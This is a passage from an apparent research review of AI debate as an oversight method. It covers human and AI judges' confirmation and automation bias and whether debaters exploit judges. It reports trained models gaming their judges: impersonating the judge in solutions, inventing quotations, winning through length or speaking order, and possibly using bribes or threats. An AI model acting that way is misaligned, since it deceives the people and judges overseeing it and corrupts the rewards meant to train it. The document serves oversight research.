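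Two further groups also answered before and after reading a debate, and only then joined a discussion with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, of 105. Neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That ten-point gain is probably a fairer estimate of the debates' effect than the 16-point gain in the group that started lowest.

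People in the combined group dropped 58 of their 167 wrong first answers (35%) and 25 of their 157 right ones (16%). The COVID-19 judges, who had stronger views and could question the debaters, dropped 45% of their wrong first answers and 15% of their right ones. The difference in corrections may reflect the subject, the debaters or the chance to ask questions, but it doesn't support the idea that judges with stronger views are harder to correct.

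The starting scores also weaken the comparison with consultancy. The consultancy group began ten points ahead of the debate group, so it had less to gain from regression to the mean. Chance could explain the gap between the final scores alone, 57.6% and 48.8%, in groups of this size. The reversals are stronger evidence that the protocols differ, because consultancy led 18 of 41 people to give up a right answer, while debate led only four of 38 to do so.

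In Carro and colleagues' study, less confident judges gained about four to five percentage points more than confident ones at every cutoff between low and high confidence that the researchers tried, but none of the differences was statistically significant. As with the COVID-19 judges, a larger gain among unsure judges would also be expected if judges weighed the arguments fairly.

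## What happens when the judge sees the AI system's answer first?

The debate judges formed an opinion before any AI system argued with them. When judges instead form their first impression from the system's answer, the opposing side is whatever counts against that answer, such as a critique, a counter-argument or something they find through research. In these experiments, people generally moved towards the system's answer. Showing them the opposing side reduced this shift, but often for right answers as well as wrong ones.

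### A chatbot that was right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this problem. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers had put every question to the chatbot in advance, and gave each person three it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong.

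Participants first estimated the probability of each answer without help. Half of them then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before talking to the chatbot. The other half went straight to the conversation, and everyone gave a final probability afterward. Because the arguments came before the chatbot's own answer, they may have kept that answer from making a strong impression rather than corrected an impression it had already made.

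People who had not read the arguments moved towards the chatbot's answer by 1.60 in log-odds, enough to take someone from 50% to 83%. Those who had read them moved by 1.07, enough to go from 50% to about 74%. A judge who knew only that the chatbot was right 75% of the time should move by the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The group that had read the arguments came very close to this, though nobody had told them how accurate the chatbot was. The other group moved further, which could be reasonable if the conversations gave them good additional evidence.

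The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Neither group beat the chatbot, which would have scored 75% alone. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot was wrong on only one question in four, so even a 16-point gain on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only about four points, which is the whole difference between the groups.

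It is less clear that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across both groups, people moved further towards the chatbot's answer when it was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80), but the arguments did not significantly change this difference (p = 0.48). The arguments may just have made people more cautious about everything the chatbot said. That caution could still have corrected some errors. People were already less sure of the chatbot's wrong answers, so a small drop would more often have taken their confidence in those answers below 50%.

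The arguments also made people's final probabilities worse by one measure, the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and the group with arguments scored 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the group without them (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues point out that the group without arguments trusted the chatbot more, which helps when the chatbot is usually right. With a less reliable chatbot, the group with arguments might score better.

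People overruled a wrong chatbot in 72 of 192 cases (38%). The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer along the way, so people only had to agree with it. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. The remaining 12 included slips and lucky guesses. Catching contradictions is a skill, but it would not work against a system that is consistently wrong.

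### Twenty minutes of research

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited more committed participants and let them check the system's claims on the web. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, again on law, medicine and Lojban, over several weeks. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, "klaku" or "krixa".

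Participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a third probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. Half the participants also received six AI-written research questions designed to help them check the answer, such as what exactly "klaku" means.

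After spending 20 minutes researching GPT-4's answer, participants were on average more confident in it than they had been after just reading it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

The participants' explanations suggest why. Many took a failure to find evidence against the answer as support for it. Recchia and colleagues quote one participant who became more confident in a wrong answer and wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another understood little of a legal question and followed the system because it was usually right.

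Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, so this reasoning is not always a mistake. Suppose a judge thinks each answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 30% of wrong answers without casting doubt on right ones. Out of 100 answers, 25 are wrong, and research exposes 7.5 of them on average. Of the 92.5 that remain, 75 are right, so the judge should now be 81% confident in each. The remaining answers include 17.5 of the 25 wrong ones, so the judge is justified in becoming more confident in most of the wrong answers. But confidence in the exposed answers falls to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers drops from 75% to 57%.

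If a judge correctly assesses how informative the evidence is, research can make them surer of a particular wrong answer, but it should lower their average confidence across many wrong answers. The participants' average confidence rose, which suggests that they misjudged what they found or failed to find.

The judges may have done so because they favoured the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret the result this way and call it confirmation bias, although automation bias would predict the same thing. Alternatively, the evidence itself may have misled the judges. There were only 12 wrong answers, all in specialised subjects, and whatever misled GPT-4 might also mislead a layperson searching the web.

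A group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate these explanations. Recchia and colleagues separately recruited ten people for such a group. Their average accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for those who saw only GPT-4's answer and 73% for those who also received research questions. But the individual scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

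The standard deviation of the scores was 12 points in this group and four among those who saw only GPT-4's answer. It would be about six points if people had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right. The tighter clustering suggests that people who saw only GPT-4's answer mostly adopted it, and so made the same mistakes. That would have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

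The AI-written research questions did not help. People who received them moved as far towards wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards right ones. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with research questions were slightly less accurate than those without (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, whom the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, but even with the bonus, people still became more confident in wrong answers.

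Recchia and colleagues asked people for a probability before showing them GPT-4's answer, so their data could be used to check whether people who at first leaned against that answer responded differently to what they found. Instead, they published results grouped by whether GPT-4 was right. These results show how far people followed GPT-4, but not whether they discounted evidence against their own first guess.

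### Is it a bias to defer to a system that is usually right?

Participants would have scored 75% if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer, slightly better than they did with 20 minutes of research per question. Accepting the answer is sensible for someone who knows little about surgery or Lojban, but agreeing with a randomly assigned consultant, as many judges did in the COVID-19 experiment, is not.

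In the weighting model, a system's good record belongs in the judge's initial log-odds, whereas discounting depends on how the judge weighs later evidence. Suppose a system that is right 75% of the time declares the path-checking function secure, and the judge knows nothing else. The initial log-odds are 1.1. A critique of strength 1 lowers them to 0.1, or about 52%, so a fair judge narrowly approves the function. A critique of strength 2 lowers them to −0.9, or 29%, so a fair judge rejects it. A judge who counts this stronger critique at half its strength ends at about 52% and approves the function, as a fair judge would after the weaker critique.

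Even reasonable deference is of little use for oversight. If the system is right 75% of the time, a judge who approves every answer is also right 75% of the time but catches none of the system's mistakes. If developers used those verdicts as rewards, they would reward wrong answers as much as right ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the system, which could negate the benefit of involving them. Evaluations of an overseer should therefore measure how differently the overseer treats right and wrong answers, as well as total accuracy.

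An influential earlier experiment seemed to show that people could do better than defer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with a language model while answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. One kind came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, with a limit of five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Each question had four options. The main results were:

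| Questions | People alone | Model alone, asked directly | Model alone, best method | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

Only four people contributed to each row, because the researchers excluded a fifth from each group for doing far better than the rest without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers would rarely get this feedback.

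Bowman and colleagues thought that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model, but when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that people did best on the MMLU questions when they sent no messages. On those questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

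By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the MMLU result. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, as people did alone. If they instead copy the model on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they will score 76%, close to the actual 75%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so people may have done more than defer to the model on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on those questions.

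The message counts alone are weaker evidence, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so cross-examination could have helped people and still be associated with wrong answers. But if people did succeed mainly by combining their own knowledge with the model's, that advantage will shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know.

### Explanations for and against a claim

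If people defer to a single explanation, an obvious remedy is to show them a second that argues the opposite. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group had no help. The others saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation that gave a verdict, both, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

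ChatGPT's single explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People who read one were right 87% of the time when it was right but only 35% when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing. On the same two groups of claims, people who read explanations for both sides were right 73% and 56% of the time. The second explanation therefore prevented many errors but also led people to reject many correct verdicts. Together, these give an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with 74% for people who read a single explanation.

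Si and colleagues' figures also show how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Each claim was either true or false, so anyone who was wrong when ChatGPT was wrong had agreed with its verdict, whether or not they had seen it. This gives the following rates of agreement:

| What people saw | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong | Difference |
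|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Passages only | 79% | 46% | 33 points |

Adding the opposing explanation reduced agreement by 14 points when ChatGPT was right and by 21 points when it was wrong. Most of the effect was a general loss of trust in ChatGPT, though people may also have become slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Each group had only 16 people, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. This possible improvement would not be visible from total accuracy alone, because people can score well by deferring to a system that is usually right.

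People's written reasons show that many did compare the two sides. About 42% of the reasons referred to which explanation was stronger. In another 27%, people said that both explanations supported the same answer, which happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it had been given. At other times it argued convincingly for a false claim, such as that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The explanation against this claim correctly put him fifth, but the one in favour repeated the claim and cited Wikipedia, and some people believed it.

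Google DeepMind researchers got a less encouraging result when they showed professional-style fact-checking reports to online workers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences from an AI system's responses, either alone or with one of nine forms of AI help. Their main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

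Workers who saw the AI's full report, with its evidence, reasoning and verdict, were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided people. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. Workers who saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts did about as well as unaided people, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the two reports, which together were twice as long as any other form of help. They also note that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

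The most useful help in this experiment was showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64% with the help and 62% without it, which was not a significant difference. People had no verdict to defer to, although the AI's choice of quotations could still have steered them. When the researchers repeated the test after people had gained more practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and full reports with verdicts and confidence levels made people less accurate.

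Neither group of researchers describes asking people for a verdict before showing them the explanations. So the results show how a second explanation changes people's reliance on the AI, but not whether people who already favored one answer gave the other side less weight.

### Do people accept valid critiques?

A valid critique should be harder to dismiss than a second explanation, because it often points to a particular sentence or line of code that the judge can check.

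Early work mostly measured whether critiques helped people find faults. Saunders and colleagues studied summaries of short texts. In one example, a model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, which anyone who had read the story could confirm in seconds. People shown such critiques found about 50% more faults than people without them, and most of the faults they reported came directly from the model's critiques. They also found 50% more of the intended faults in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

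This shows that people used the critiques, but their task was to look for faults. A judge who has to decide whether to approve an answer may be less receptive to critiques, especially after forming a good opinion of the answer.

McAleese and colleagues gave experienced programmers a harder task, reviewing code that an AI system had written. Some began with a review written by CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by programmers working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, so they evidently had good reason to delete some comments. But the number of deletions does not show how many valid comments they also deleted, or whether they deleted more valid comments when they had first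 thought the code was sound.

Later studies suggest that people may trust critiques too much. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people assessed AI answers to exam questions, then AI critiques of answers. On one set of mathematics questions, the AI's answers were right 46% of the time. People were right 53% of the time when criticising the answers and 56% when criticising the critiques. With a larger model, their confidence on mathematics rose from 2.19 when answering the questions themselves to 3.63 at the highest level of critique. Greater confidence is useful only if people are also right more often, and in the first example accuracy rose only slightly between the two levels of critique.

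A judge's first impression can also come from the critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the critique anchored their ratings, a danger the 2026 paper raises, or simply because they had all read the same information. Four ratings of one paper are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

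Asking people to be critical, like giving them AI-written research questions, does not reliably help them find real faults. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that encouraged people to question an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. The researchers counted both the errors people missed and the faults they saw in sound work. People prompted about the plan's assumptions had the lowest estimated accuracy, below those given no prompts.

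None of the results above shows how often people who had first approved an answer then accepted a valid critique of it. Measuring this would require recording each judge's verdict before showing the critique, and knowing which critiques are valid. It would also require invalid critiques for comparison, since a high acceptance rate could otherwise mean that judges believed every objection.

The closest approximation is a side experiment by McAleese and colleagues. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", ran CriticGPT on them, and asked people to look again at the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second person gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

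The increase from 6% to 24% suggests that critiques can overturn a favourable verdict. However, the people who read the critiques were apparently not the ones who had rated the answers "flawless", so they had no earlier approval to defend. The sample also included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse on average than the rest. Some of the increase may come from this selection rather than from the critiques' influence on readers.

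The 24% also doesn't measure how often people accepted valid critiques, because nobody established how many of the reported problems were real. Assuming people accepted only valid critiques, they accepted about 72% of them if a third of the reported problems were real, but only about 27% if 90% were. The first rate would suggest that readers were fairly open to correction, and the second that they dismissed most of the valid objections.

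## Can an AI debater exploit the judge's leaning?

In the cases discussed so far, judges leaned towards an answer because of what they already believed or because an AI system had endorsed it. The order of the speeches or the way the debaters write can also make a judge lean towards an answer. If the leaning is predictable, a debater rewarded for winning may learn to exploit it. This is one form of judge hacking, which means winning a debate by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right.

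### Rhetorical techniques in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can affect a verdict. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each debater set the scene, argued its case and replied to the other. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the original story, and earned a bonus for siding with the debater who accused the culprit.

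In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four techniques: building its later speeches around facts from its opening (to encourage anchoring), committing logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or writing longer speeches. The true side used the technique in half of these debates and the false side in the other half. In the remaining four debates, neither side used any of these techniques.

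Judges sided with the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a technique, and 50% of the time when the second speaker used one. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using the technique (p = 0.002). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. No technique's effect was statistically significant on its own, but only about 75 people judged each one.

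The design probably made the techniques look more powerful than they would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, whereas a real opponent could respond to the manipulated version and point out a fallacy. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been right to find them somewhat more persuasive.

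Judges were right in 51% of the plain debates and 52% of the manipulated ones. Debaters used the techniques to argue for the right answer as often as for the wrong one, so average accuracy did not fall. However, 51% is hardly better than chance. The debaters had strong material for both suspects, and judges could neither read the story nor ask questions. Judges who cannot tell from the evidence who is right may be easier to sway with style.

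Only 30% of people who had read a manipulated debate picked the correct side when Liu and colleagues asked after the verdict which side seemed more biased. These people had sided with the manipulator 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Recognising a technique may have helped them resist it, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased after rejecting it. They were no better at identifying the manipulator. Experience of judging debates did not reliably protect people either.

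Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is difficult to manipulate through text alone. They also did not ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so their results don't show whether these techniques work better on those who already favour the manipulator's side.

### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any technique. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where they were right 75% and 32% of the time. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may reflect how hard each story was.

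The table compares the four stories. The readers' column gives the share of full-story readers' votes on the culprit that were "guilty". Accuracy for human judges includes only those who explained their verdicts, and the last column covers six AI models judging the plain debate.

| Story | True side spoke | Readers voting the culprit guilty | Human judges who were right | AI judges who were right |
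|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 82% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 58% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 66% | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 88% | 51% | 5 of 6 |

Even if order made no difference, the two stories with the highest accuracy would both have the true side first one time in six by chance. The significance level that Liu and colleagues report for the overall gap (p < 0.001) does not account for this, because it treats the 369 verdicts as independent although they concern only four stories.

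But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The readers' votes suggest that each speaking order had one easy story and one hard one. On the easy stories, judges were right 72% of the time when the truth came first and 51% when it came second. On the hard ones, the figures were 66% and 29%. On the plain debates, the AI judges gave 8 correct verdicts out of 12 when the truth came second and 5 out of 12 when it came first. So the case for the truth was not obviously weaker when it came second, unless AI judges favour whoever speaks second.

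There is some evidence that AI debaters exploit the judge's leaning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions before a weaker AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can respond to the first speaker's latest argument and also makes the final argument, which goes unanswered.

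Another explanation is that the second speaker often had the easier side. The first debater chose its side after reading a description of a judge with views opposed to its own, and often chose the side this imaginary judge would like. The real judge was told to be objective, and gave the same answer to a question about 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. The first debater may therefore often have picked the side the real judge found less convincing.

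In Liu and colleagues' debates, the human judges favoured the first speaker even though the second had the last word. This is consistent with people forming an impression from the opening account and then discounting the reply. To confirm it, researchers would need to ask judges for a verdict after the first speech and again at the end.

Developers can randomise speaking order so that it doesn't consistently favour one debater, but they have no similarly simple way to balance a judge's leaning towards a particular answer.

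### What training does with a predictable leaning

The earlier example of a judge who is initially 60% sure that the path-checking function is secure shows how a leaning can affect training. If a debater's reward is the judge's final probability for its answer, a fair judge and one who counts Bob's objection at half its strength give these rewards:

| Judge | Reward for arguing "secure" (false) | Reward for arguing "insecure" (true) |
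|---|---|---|
| Weighs both sides fairly | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Discounts the opposing side | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If a system can choose its answer, a fair judge teaches it to call such functions insecure, while a discounting judge teaches it to call them secure, even though the argument for the true answer is twice as strong. The system only has to repeat whichever answer has been rewarded more, so it can learn this without knowing what judges believe or intending to deceive them.

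Discounting does much less damage when judges lean in different directions. A discounting judge who starts 60% sure that the function is insecure gives full weight to Bob's case and half weight to Alice's, and ends at 87% for "insecure". If half the judges lean each way, the true answer gets an average reward of about 0.64, so training still favours it. In this example, the false answer gets a higher average reward only if more than about four in five judges lean towards "secure".

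If the experimenter assigns the sides, Alice cannot switch answers but can still choose her arguments. She may learn to open with a falsehood that judges already believe, as Irving and colleagues feared. Both debaters can learn to use jargon or write at length, so these advantages may partly cancel out. But if judges commonly believe that functions like this one are secure, that belief helps only the debater who defends "secure".

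A debater might also exploit weaknesses other than the judge's leaning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* compares exploiting a human judge to exploiting a software bug, and adds that debaters could try bribes or threats. These would work as long as the judge believed them, even if the debater could not carry them out.

### Random errors and shared errors

Whether judges make the same mistakes matters more than how often they make them. Suppose nine judges each judge 70% of functions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all misjudge the same 30% of functions, the vote will be wrong on that 30%, and adding judges will not help.

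Training has a similar averaging effect even with one judge per debate, because it uses a great many debates. If judges make mistakes independently, the true answer about any function wins 70% of the time, so the noise slows learning but the true answer is still rewarded more often. If they all make the same mistakes, the false answer always wins on 30% of the functions. A system can learn when a false answer will win if those functions have something recognisable in common, such as a familiar-looking test.

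Wrong verdicts can also do more damage when a system learns from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models training as a series of questions. On each question, the system proposes an answer, the debaters produce arguments, and the system is told the judge's verdict but never the correct answer.

Lechner and colleagues prove that there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct, but *k* wrong verdicts force any learner to make at least a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer directly but some of the answers are wrong, a learner can keep the total to *k* plus terms that grow more slowly. With *d* = 10 and 20 wrong verdicts, that could mean on the order of 200 mistakes in debate, compared with 20 plus a smaller amount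 in ordinary learning. The result holds even if the two debaters cooperate, but it describes a worst case on specially constructed problems. Wrong verdicts may cause fewer mistakes in typical training.

Independence also matters in the theory of recursive debate, in which debaters break a hard question into simpler ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes one such protocol. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains that one of the protocol's guarantees relies on a majority vote among pieces of evidence for each smaller claim, which must be independent of each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot check for independence, and list this as an open problem. If one misconception affects how people read every piece of evidence, the pieces may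 all agree and still be misleading.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata also call for solutions to judge hacking in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). Liu and colleagues cite it on the strengths and weaknesses of replacing a single judge with a jury.

Shared error is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use debate to argue that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Two of the paper's main claims are that a system that has become good at the debate game will be mostly honest, and that the setting where it works can tolerate some errors.

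Random mistakes by judges are fairly compatible with both claims, because honesty is still rewarded on average and the remaining errors are scattered. Shared mistakes cast doubt on the first claim, since a system could become good at debate partly by telling judges what they already believe. They also make the second claim harder to defend, because a company may be able to tolerate occasional false results on unrelated questions, but not consistently false results about whether its own safety methods work.

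### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how training affects debaters. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the simplest version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. Alice's reward was the proportion of eight separate verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

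Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Averaging eight verdicts reduced the judge's random errors but could not remove errors the judge made every time.

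With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob. Rewarding Alice directly for correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

Just showing the judge two solutions did not have the same benefit. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two solutions, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one. The judge based its choices partly on things other than correctness, and neither solution included criticism of the other.

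Debate created a new problem because Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

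They saw more of it when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. This judge gave the opposing argument too much weight. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. Her reply exposed Bob's inventions and also meant that he no longer spoke last, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

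Instructions had little effect once they conflicted with the rewards. Some versions of Bob were told to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they rarely did. In another test, Alice was told to give wrong answers, but she learned during training to ignore this and solve the problems. Telling debaters to be honest is therefore unlikely to protect judges whose shared errors reward dishonesty.

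The judge's weaknesses also seemed to carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on fewer problems, rewards from the judge held up better on unseen problems than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that the same trick may fool the judge on all kinds of problems, while mathematical skills only help with particular kinds. Human judges who share a belief about a whole class of questions could be exploited in the same way.

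Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment around the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training made the solver in that experiment more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with false objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the two studies' results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already solve well, and then limited its reasoning to make room for improvement. The studies also used different models, so it is hard to know which difference mattered.

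Exploiting a judge does not require training the debater. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had models produce several candidate arguments and kept the best one. Selecting from ten candidates raised accuracy by 20–40% and, in some cases, led to judge hacking, so selection can reward tricks as well as better arguments.

None of these training experiments used human judges or questions on which the judge had a strong prior belief, and the exploits they found mostly concern style, length and false claims. Another test by Kenton and colleagues is closer to the question of discounting. They used the correct answers to train Bob, rewarding him for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by criticising Alice's solution or supporting it. He improved only slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to do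 it reasonably well, so he could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble convincing the judge.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or "too stubborn to change its initial assessment". Averaging more verdicts would help with inconsistency, but not with stubbornness. They could tell which it was by asking the judge for several verdicts before Bob speaks and several after. An inconsistent judge's verdicts would vary even before Bob spoke, while a stubborn judge would give much the same verdict each time and seldom change it after he spoke, even when he was right.

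## Do AI judges favour the side they already believe?

Researchers often use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy, for example, used about five million model calls and no human judges. Training needs even more verdicts, so developers who adopt a two-sided protocol will probably leave most of the judging to AI. Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem if the AI judges discount opposing arguments, and researchers can learn little about human judges from AI judges that treat arguments differently.

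### Giving an AI judge a false belief

Carro and colleagues had both people and AI models judge their debates about little-known technologies. The AI judges were weaker models than the debaters. Before any debate, five commercial models chose the right specific statement between 85% and 93% of the time, so they had few errors to correct.

The researchers therefore assigned each judge a general belief, such as that nobody has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They did this in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and also told the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective". They showed every debate to one judge with the true belief and one with the false belief.

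The judge chose between two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. The prompt for the second choice included the judge's earlier answer and instructions to take it into account. The judge was told to rely only on its prior belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge, but it could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the assigned belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false, but neither change was significant. The changes were larger when the final question was about a different statement on the same subject, with accuracy rising from 88.9% to 96.5% for a true belief and falling from 14.6% to 5.6% for a false one. Both of these changes were significant before correction for multiple tests.

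Other models responded differently. The table covers judges with a false belief, with the researchers' percentages converted into counts:

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Wrong first answers dropped | Right first answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 6 of 165 (4%) | 28 of 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 12 of 186 (6%) | 9 of 12 |
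| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 42 of 163 (26%) | 24 of 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 40 of 191 (21%) | 7 of 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected a fair number of their wrong answers, while the other three models corrected very few. But all five gave up most of their initial right answers, 91 out of 113 in total. These judges held a false belief, so their right answers were the ones that conflicted with it.

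### Discounting or obedience?

A judge that was only following its instructions could also produce these results, which look like strong confirmation bias. The researchers required each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs. In the supersonic debate, one debater says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and cites Concorde. The other replies that a country cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. A judge with the false belief may at first have chosen the ban without noticing that it conflicts with that belief. Once the second debater points out the conflict, a judge following its instructions switches to the wrong answer, and it may do so without giving the argument for the ban less weight than it deserves.

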